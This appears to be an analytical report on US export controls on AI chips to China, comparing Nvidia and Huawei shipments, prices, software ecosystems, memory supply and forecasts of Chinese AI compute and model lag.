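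Huang's zero is also hard to reconcile with IDC's 34%, which represents 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in six months. He was probably referring to data-centre chips that Nvidia sells to China under licence. Nvidia said in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from that market. IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they included smuggled ones. Huang gave his figure while arguing against the controls, and it was out of date by the autumn.

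Huawei's chairman, Xu, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, ServerNews reported. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức noted in *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* that he gave no sales figures. Nvidia was still 106,000 chips ahead in the first half of the year, by IDC's count.

Xu's claim is more plausible when measured by revenue. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, or $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, in the quarter that ended in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That was far more than in either of the two previous quarters, but the figure excludes Nvidia's workstation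 cards, which Chinese companies also use for AI, and anything smuggled in.

Huawei's own forecast of $12 billion may be too low. It works out to $8,000 a chip if Huawei ships the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects, but at the start of the year Huawei was charging about $9,000 for the 950PR, its cheapest current chip. The forecast also predates most of the year's price rises. However, the gap could also mean that large customers get discounts or that Huawei will ship fewer chips than Epoch AI expects.

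### How Huawei gains share in a shortage

IDC's figures show how domestic firms can gain share while buyers get few extra chips. Nvidia shipped 44% fewer accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of about 530,000. Huawei shipped about 270,000 more, and other Chinese firms made up most of the difference. Total shipments rose by only about 5%, while Nvidia's worldwide revenue was doubling.

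The change in compute depends on which American chip the Ascend replaces. An Ascend gives its buyer more compute than an H20, which by McGuire's comparison has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200, but much less than a smuggled B200.

Huawei raised its chip prices in 2026, a sign that Chinese supply had not caught up with demand. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000 in September, and the 910C from about 90,000 to over 110,000, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei's most advanced chip, the 950DT, rose to about 250,000 yuan before it went on sale, 20 to 50% more than Huawei had quoted customers two months earlier. Cambricon and two smaller chipmakers also raised their prices.

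The immediate cause of Huawei's price increases was the cost of memory. Chinese chipmakers buy much of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. The increases are therefore more direct evidence of a parts shortage than of a surge in orders. But Huawei can pass the cost on only because its customers have no cheaper alternative.

Huawei's 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, according to a source cited in the German article *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), and the B200 has roughly four and a half times its computing power. In a normal market, the 950DT would be very hard to sell at that price. Huawei used to offer better value. Its 910B had about a third of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at about a third of the price, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

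Chinese companies also pay heavily for the Nvidia chips they can find. In late October an unofficial seller asked more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year before, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is 750,000 yuan per H200, including its share of the server. An H200 has about twice the computing power of an Ascend 950DT, so the buyer would pay around 50% more per unit of compute than for the 950DT. Part of that premium covers the rest of the server, and the price comes from a single source. Still, a company that considered Ascend an equal substitute would have little reason to pay the premium.

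Chinese demand is also strong for a much weaker Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that American rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. At list price, those orders are worth almost three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10% of what they ordered. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so real demand is probably lower, but even a third of the orders would roughly match Huawei's expected AI chip revenue.

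### What happened when Washington relented

Washington has twice barred an Nvidia chip and then allowed it back. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rule. The chip sold poorly at first, but sales recovered after Nvidia cut its price in 2024 to more than 10% below that of Huawei's 910B. Blablová and Rahman estimate that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips that year, mostly H20s and the older H800.

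In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which froze the orders. Three months later Nvidia said it would get licences and promised Chinese customers about 700,000 chips. Beijing then told companies to stop buying them, citing security concerns. Nvidia halted production, and the chips meant for China sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

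Beijing's guidance on the H20 was not a formal ban, but by September Nvidia had still not made the shipments Washington had approved, according to MyBroadband's *Huawei launches AI chip tech to take on Nvidia*. China's internet regulator went further with the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. It ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their purchases, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

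The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted. The officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The American terms had also caused problems. Washington routed the chips through the United States to collect its 25% charge, which made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities. It also required buyers to use the chips inside China, which conflicted with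 Beijing's instruction to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

In July Beijing relaxed a little, telling companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would have been 100,000, compared with the 750,000 that Washington had authorised.

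Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 or so chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia can hardly have been paid for all of them. Its Hopper sales that quarter were $2.4 billion, which would cover only about 210,000 chips even at $11,400 each, the price of a much weaker card. Either someone in the supply chain still owned most of the stock, or the count is too high. If the count is right, Beijing was keeping out computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

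Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China that month without giving a reason. A week earlier it had lost Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, and the Trump administration had just issued its rule on overseas data centres. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused to accept the H200s even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

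### Whether the controls or Beijing closed the market

Nvidia did not regain its lost share when Washington relented. Critics of the controls see this as lasting damage, because China learned from the ban not to rely on American chips and no later licence could change that. Xu makes this case when he says that Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed. The timing also fits this view, since China bought about a million Nvidia chips in 2024 without much official resistance, and Beijing began to obstruct purchases only after Washington had frozen H20 orders in April 2025. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China now believes it can supply itself.

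The other reading is that Beijing would have protected its chipmakers anyway once they had something to sell. It had wanted domestic chips for decades, and Huawei could not supply AI accelerators in large numbers until about 2025. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said in December 2025 that China was refusing the H200 because it wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei" (Eastland 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). That week Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in new incentives for chipmakers.

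A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains how Beijing rations imports better than fear of a cut-off does. Companies keep the H200s they have bought even if Washington later bans sales, so a government worried about future bans has good reason to let them stock up now. Beijing instead blocked most H200s, admitting some for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserving inference for Chinese chips. Its security concerns may be genuine, but they would apply to training chips as well.

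But protection and fear of American bans are hard to separate, because Beijing values a domestic chip industry partly as insurance against those bans. The controls also made protection less disruptive. If Beijing had told its internet companies to give up Nvidia in 2021, they would have lost almost their whole supply. By 2025 Washington had already barred the best chips, Huawei's output had grown, and engineers had started to adapt their software. So the controls probably brought Beijing's restrictions forward, even if it would have imposed them eventually.

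McGuire offered a third explanation in December 2025, that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. Trump's approval of the H200 that month seemed to support this, but Beijing then spent most of a year obstructing the H200 as well. It could have been holding out for Blackwell, the next generation, although that would have set back Chinese companies, which were short of compute.

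Chinese companies still seem to want Nvidia's chips. They ordered H20s, H200s and RTX cards whenever they could, and gave up the purchases when officials told them to. Beijing also presses them to buy domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports pressure for Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand, and companies need official approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. The lasting change is therefore in government policy more than in buyers' preferences, so Beijing could reverse it faster than it could revive lost demand.

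Neither reading makes a strong case for lifting the chip controls now. If the controls permanently damaged Nvidia's position, lifting them will not repair it. If Beijing would have shut Nvidia out anyway, the controls cost Nvidia less than it claims. They also deny China less than they appear to, since Beijing would turn away some of the chips that Washington bars.

### The case for selling chips but not tools

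The H200 decision relaxed the controls on chips but left those on chipmaking equipment in place. Supporters of this combination want China to depend on American accelerators while it lacks the machines to make many of its own. Every sale to a Chinese developer takes a sale from Huawei, leaving it less money for research, and keeps the developer writing programs for Nvidia's software. Sacks said the plan was to sell "not the best but lagging chips" to take market share from Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express.

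Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and the company blames "overbroad export controls" for helping its foreign competitors. The argument could still be right, since the H20's price cut in 2024 shows that Nvidia and Huawei compete when both have chips to spare.

They had far fewer to spare in 2026. McGuire replies that Chinese demand exceeds Huawei's supply, so imported chips add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales. He calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Huawei's price rises and Xu's admission that he cannot meet domestic demand support McGuire's argument.

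Imports could still hurt Huawei by lowering its prices. If enough H200s arrived to push the price of the 950PR from 80,000 yuan back to 60,000, Huawei would still sell all 750,000 it plans to make, but it would earn 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) less. That would reduce its research budget, though the Chinese state could replace the money.

Nvidia would take customers from Huawei only if it sold enough chips to end the shortage. By then Chinese developers would have nearly all the compute they wanted, and the chip controls would no longer limit them. Selling only a few chips would preserve the shortage but do little to Huawei. Selling chips therefore delays Chinese self-sufficiency only by giving up most of what the controls are meant to achieve in the meantime. Someone who expects compute to matter much more in the 2030s than in the next few years might accept that tradeoff.

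Beijing can also undermine the plan because it decides which American chips enter China. It can admit those that Huawei cannot match and block those that would compete with Huawei's Ascend chips, which is roughly what it did in July 2026. China then gets American chips for training AI models while Huawei keeps its customers. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Sacks himself acknowledged that Beijing seemed to have worked out the American strategy.

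### CUDA, CANN and DeepSeek

The best argument for selling chips to China is that Nvidia's software makes it hard to switch to Chinese ones. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Most developers build models in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs the calculations using CUDA routines that Nvidia has spent years tuning to its hardware. To move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers must replace those routines with ones from CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, and then find out why the model runs slowly or crashes.

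Huawei's CANN software came out in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA. Developers have complained of bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the AI company iFlytek to help convert their code and keep the systems running.

That work improves CANN for everyone else. A training run on thousands of chips exposes faults that Huawei's own tests miss, and once Huawei fixes a fault for Tencent, later customers don't run into it. Having more users also makes it worthwhile for outsiders to write tools and guides. The controls speed this up by giving companies a reason to put up with bad software until it improves. This part of the incentive effect depends least on foreign machines, because Huawei can improve CANN without buying anything from ASML.

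DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, shows both the progress and its limits. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek optimised V4, its April 2026 model, for Ascend and CANN, and gave early access for this work to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services were running V4 within hours of its release, and the demand helped push up the price of the 950PR.

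DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost about $6 billion, equal to half of Huawei's expected AI revenue for 2026. DeepSeek intends to run its models on them but, like other leading Chinese developers, still trains largely on Nvidia chips.

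Inference is easier than training to move to Chinese chips because the developer has to make only one finished model work well and can then run it millions of times. Training involves far more experiments, and thousands of chips must exchange data for weeks without a serious failure. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Chinese developers still use CUDA for training despite the controls, partly because they can get some Nvidia chips through smugglers or use them in rented data centres.

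Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, says that Nvidia's CUDA software matters much less to leading AI laboratories than it did two years ago, because newer models rely less on its special features. DeepSeek has also released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier for other developers to use. But HiSilicon has a commercial interest in this claim, and Tom's Hardware says that CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, still has far fewer users, even with a reported four million developers.

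If HiSilicon is right that software moves easily from Nvidia to Huawei, the argument for selling chips is weaker, because a few more years of American sales would create little lasting dependence. But software could also move back, so Huawei would keep its customers only while its chips were good value or Beijing kept the alternatives out. If CUDA does still tie developers to Nvidia, the controls have loosened that tie more than Huawei could have alone, and this part of the incentive effect would outlast the controls.

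### Whether lost Chinese sales weaken American research

Critics such as Long also argue that lost Chinese sales leave American chipmakers with less money for research. CEPA cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found export controls had cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion and reduced their borrowing, profits and employment. The analysis covered controls in all industries since 1997, so it does not isolate the effect of controls on AI chips.

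In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher tested the claim on the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a list of leading chip firms. He read their earnings calls to find out which companies the 2019 restrictions on Huawei or the October 2022 controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each measure.

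| Measure | Change in research spending, affected companies | Change, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

After the 2019 listing, patent filings also rose faster at the affected companies (21%) than at others (12%). It was too early to count patents for the 2022 controls. Schumacher found no manager who reported in earnings calls after the 2019 listing that the controls had reduced innovation.

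The controls did not cause the 68% increase. They covered chips for AI data centres, and Schumacher points out that the companies making such chips were booming. Those companies might have spent even more with full access to China. He also chose his companies from the index as of 30 September 2024, the end of his study period, so his sample would miss any company that had done badly enough to drop out by then. His results rule out a visible collapse in research, but not a smaller loss.

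Nvidia's results for 2026 suggest that any loss is small for now. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October was $115.8 billion, up from $57 billion a year earlier. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that revenue, compared with 20 to 25% before the controls, according to McGuire. Even the $50 billion a year that Huang hoped for would be about 11% of revenue at the latest quarter's pace.

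Nvidia can do without China because it sells everything it can make. TSMC has limited capacity, so a chip made for a Chinese customer displaces one that Nvidia could sell elsewhere. Nvidia is expected to give most of its TSMC capacity from 2027 to its new Rubin chips, which partly explains why it cannot fill the RTX PRO 5500 orders, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on overseas data centres might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in 2027. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting.

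If demand outside China fell, Nvidia would have chips to spare, and each lost Chinese sale would reduce its revenue and perhaps its research. Smaller companies that depend more on China could suffer sooner. But the leading AI chip companies have so far had record sales and fast-growing research budgets under the controls, so there is little sign that the controls are helping China catch up by slowing those companies' progress.

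## Whether China's lag in AI compute is shrinking

To catch up, Chinese chipmakers must improve faster than Nvidia, and whether they are doing so depends on the measure. Huawei's chips will probably stay about as many years behind Nvidia's as they are now. Huawei's share of total output will fall if one counts all its chips, but rise if one counts only those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent foreign chips, so they have far more compute than Huawei alone could supply. Their AI models trail American ones by only a few months.

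### The lag per chip

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Ascend 950, new in 2026, has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is likely to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. On this measure, Huawei's lag is staying about the same.

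The performance gap can widen while the time lag stays the same, because each new Nvidia chip is much faster than the last. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio will be about 17.5 in 2027, once Nvidia's Rubin is on sale, and McGuire estimates 17. Both assume that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, won't arrive until the end of that year. Huawei has since said that the training version, the 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, so Rubin would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip for most of 2027. That gap would still be wider than in 2026, and Huawei may have few 960DTs to sell if it can't get enough memory for them.

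Buyers with a fixed budget might care more about computing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which put Nvidia's advantage at only 3.4 to one. But the 950DT's price has risen to about $37,000, which raises the advantage to more than six to one. Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300, so the comparison matters more for Huawei's prospects abroad.

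Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed, whereas traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system shares links that may be congested. Good software can keep most traffic between nearby chips, in which case Huawei's systems may perform better than its chips' ratings suggest. But chip supply still limits how many systems Huawei can build, and the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only about 180 full-size ones.

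### Why Huawei's share falls from 4% to 1%

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about 1% in 2028. The 2026 figure includes chips that use foreign HBM or cheaper, slower memory, which account for about 760,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents that year. The 2028 figure excludes them because the stockpile of foreign HBM will probably be gone by then and Huawei's published plans include no more chips with the slower memory.

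Counting only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's output rises about eightfold, from 120,000 H100e to just under 1 million, while Nvidia's rises about fourfold, from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Huawei goes from about 1/200 of Nvidia's output to about 1/100. Its total output falls from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's because it runs out of old foreign stock, even though its domestic supply chain is growing faster than Nvidia from a tiny base. If the gap kept halving every two years after 2028, it would close in about 2041.

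Huawei's plans could change. If it still made 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028, its share would be about 1.4% instead of 1%. Smuggled memory could add more, but Epoch AI calculates that even ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion, an implausible amount to smuggle.

The table splits Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's Chinese-HBM output into its parts. Multiplying the first two rows gives the third.

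| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Total computing power | About 200 to 1 | About 100 to 1 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

In 2026, Huawei's main shortage is memory. By 2028 it will have much more memory, but the chips using it will be far weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC. The 2028 figures also depend on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose final specifications are uncertain.

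### CXMT's expansion

Most of the extra memory would have to come from CXMT. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT is also expanding its overall capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that it runs three factories that each process about 100,000 wafers a month, is building two more and is seeking funds for another, which could bring its total above 600,000. It can afford to build because it made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

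That profit may slow the move to HBM. CXMT's main business, ordinary memory, had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of the year. CXMT gives up that margin on every wafer it switches to HBM, and most of its HBM stacks still fail. Its share prospectus lists no HBM project. But Beijing could press CXMT to make HBM anyway, and Chinese accelerator designers are paying very high prices for it.

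Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, wrote that CXMT was reportedly planning to start producing HBM3E despite low yields. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, CXMT is making HBM3E in small quantities and plans to expand production in 2027. T-Head and Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products that year, so Huawei will have to compete with them for the supply.

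Epoch AI's model may put the expansion of Chinese HBM production about a year too early, unless CXMT is quietly making the older HBM3 for Huawei. If the whole expansion slipped by a year, Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese HBM would be roughly 600,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1/170 of Nvidia's output. The gap would have barely narrowed since 2026.

### Stacking logic by 2030

SMIC cannot print much finer patterns without EUV machines, so Huawei plans to fit more transistors into a chip by stacking one layer of logic on another, a design called LogicFolding that Xu credited to American pressure. Huawei is trying it first in phones, with a 2026 Kirin processor that has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint than the previous one, even though Huawei stacked only the most critical parts. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip, expected in 2028, will reportedly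 stack logic too, using TSMC's much finer 1.6-nanometre process.

Accelerators are harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. At the defect rate used earlier for Huawei's dies, about half of stacked pairs of Kirin-sized dies would have two good dies, compared with little more than one in a hundred pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that bond whole wafers. An Ascend also draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip, and stacking makes the heat harder to remove.

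The export controls probably helped steer Huawei towards stacking, since they do not cover most of the machines that align and bond wafers. They do cover some machines that make the vertical connections between layers, and Epoch AI thinks those restrictions will matter most when Huawei tries to raise yields or add a third layer. Huawei wants its phone chips to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Even if it succeeds, the stacked chips would use more power and cost more than single-layer chips of the same density.

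### An optimistic case for 2030

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, compared with the 1.4 million some analysts expect, and 30% of the wafers are for HBM. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This rough estimate depends on a guess about the specifications of the Ascend that Huawei will be selling by then.

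In that case Huawei would pass most fixed thresholds while remaining far behind. It would make 10 million H100e in less than a year, compared with more than eleven years at its 2026 rate. Controls would then have failed to keep China below 10 million H100e, but they would still be preserving an American lead.

Comparing Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028 understates the gap between them, because Nvidia's output will keep growing. China catches up only if its output grows faster than the frontier's. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Huawei falls well short of that pace in 2026. The number of chips it produces nearly doubles, but their total computing power rises by only about 60%, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C.

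Huawei would have to grow 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year to get from 1 million H100e in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030, which is faster than 2.5-fold. The table is based on Huawei keeping up that pace until it reaches parity, with three possible growth rates for Nvidia after 2028.

| Nvidia's growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030, H100e | Huawei's share in 2030 | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
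| None | 100 million | 12–18% | 2031–2032 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 225 million | 5–8% | 2032–2034 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 625 million | 2–3% | 2037–2042 |

If Nvidia's growth slowed from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, parity would come four to nine years sooner. Epoch AI finds some evidence that sales growth is already slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations. The dates in the last row also depend on Huawei more than tripling its output every year for around a decade, so they are probably too early.

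### Forecasts that are kinder to China

The Associated Press reported that some analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. The comparison is reasonable for memory, since the 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data a second, more than the H100. However, the 950DT has only about half the computing power of either Nvidia chip. A company that mainly runs finished models would therefore rate it higher than a company that trains models would.

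In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that Nvidia's best chip was only about three times as powerful as Huawei's best, the 910C, many of whose dies came from TSMC. They compared 16-bit performance, whereas Epoch AI's later comparison uses 4-bit numbers, on which Nvidia's newer chips have a larger lead. Blablová and Rahman also found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by 24% a year, against 13% elsewhere, and thought parity in bandwidth was possible within a generation unless the HBM controls prevented it. But Nvidia is raising its bandwidth from 8 terabytes a second with Blackwell to 22 with Rubin.

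Forecasts based on factory capacity can look even better for China. Patel and colleagues wrote that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, which is true only if nearly every die works. At the yield assumed earlier for the 950, those wafers would give about 1 million working dies a month, enough for 4.8 million chips a year, or 2.4 million H100e, if Huawei could get enough memory.

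SMIC itself is aiming far higher, for 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within two years and 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. A fifth of the 2030 output would be enough for about 12 million H100 equivalents a year, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic case. But SMIC would need many more lithography machines than Chinese toolmakers can supply, and the memory makers would have to meet their own targets at the same time.

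Making more chips would not be enough to shrink China's lag. In McGuire's deliberately generous scenario, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend chips in 2027, five times as many as in 2025, but its output of computing power still falls to 2% of Nvidia's. He and Epoch AI disagree about how many chips Huawei can make, but both expect Nvidia's output to grow faster than Huawei's over the next year or two.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

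Huawei's output is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk puts the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic chips provide about 900,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 450,000. Rented foreign capacity is the largest and least certain part, at just over 1 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, though the agreement may be partly luck given how uncertain the estimates are.

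Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. One starts from alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

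Customs records suggest that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from 5% to about 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is about 10% since 2022, and ChinaTalk's total is about an eighth or slightly more. The table adds the categories one at a time, using Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, ChinaTalk's figures for the rest and a world total of about 20 million H100e.

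| What the total includes | China's compute, H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| The above and other Chinese chips | 1.4 million | 7% |
| The above and smuggled chips | 2.0 million | 10% |
| The above and rented foreign capacity | 3.0 million | 15% |

These estimates therefore conflict much less than they seem to. The full total matters most for judging what Chinese developers can do today, while the compute China owns is the better guide to what it could keep using if Washington cut off everything else.

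In a newer study reported by ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026. It forecasts 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with rented capacity rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. That is growth of only about 1.9-fold in a year. The forecast predates the November rule on overseas data centres. If the rule kept rented capacity at 1 million, the 2027 total would be 7 million.

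China's compute is also spread over many sites, which makes the largest training runs harder. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100 equivalents and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It now has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

None of these shares measures the window directly, because the window depends on how much compute China would have had without the controls. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. A fifth of its 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100e, as much as the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies have in total. But China's share might well have fallen even without the controls, since American companies have increased their spending enormously. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites projections that the largest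 American cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and the largest Chinese ones $102 billion. If Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips in proportion to that spending, they would get about 2.7 million H100e in 2026, still more than twice what Chinese chipmakers will produce. They would probably get more than that without the controls, which hold down Chinese spending.

### Why Chinese models trail by months

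Chinese AI models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The Institute for Progress estimates a lag of 6.5 months, even though it puts U.S. training compute at about 16 times China's. If Huawei's chips are three to four years behind, the models' much shorter lag needs explaining.

Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, which they imported before the bans, smuggled in or rent abroad. The United States has accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of training partly on restricted American chips in third countries. China's embassy denies this. American developers use only part of their country's compute. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top laboratories, so the gap between two developers can be much smaller than the gap between their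 countries.

Better algorithms also shorten the lag that a given gap in compute produces. By McGuire's figures, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would therefore be about 23 months behind if nothing else changed. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and everyone learned of them, each developer's effective compute would grow 12.6-fold a year and the lag would shrink to about 13 months.

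The Institute for Progress would also expect a lead of thirteen months from American compute alone, according to Heffernan. It thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China rejects American accusations that its developers distil American models aggressively. If the institute is right, distillation can bring Chinese models close to American ones but is unlikely to put them ahead, because it requires a better model to copy.

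Published scores may also make Chinese models look closer than they are. On Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model led by about 2.7% in March 2026. Yet an American and British government assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far weaker than the latest American models in cyber capabilities. A shortage of compute also limits how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developers can run, which test scores don't measure. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices probably explain part of the gap.

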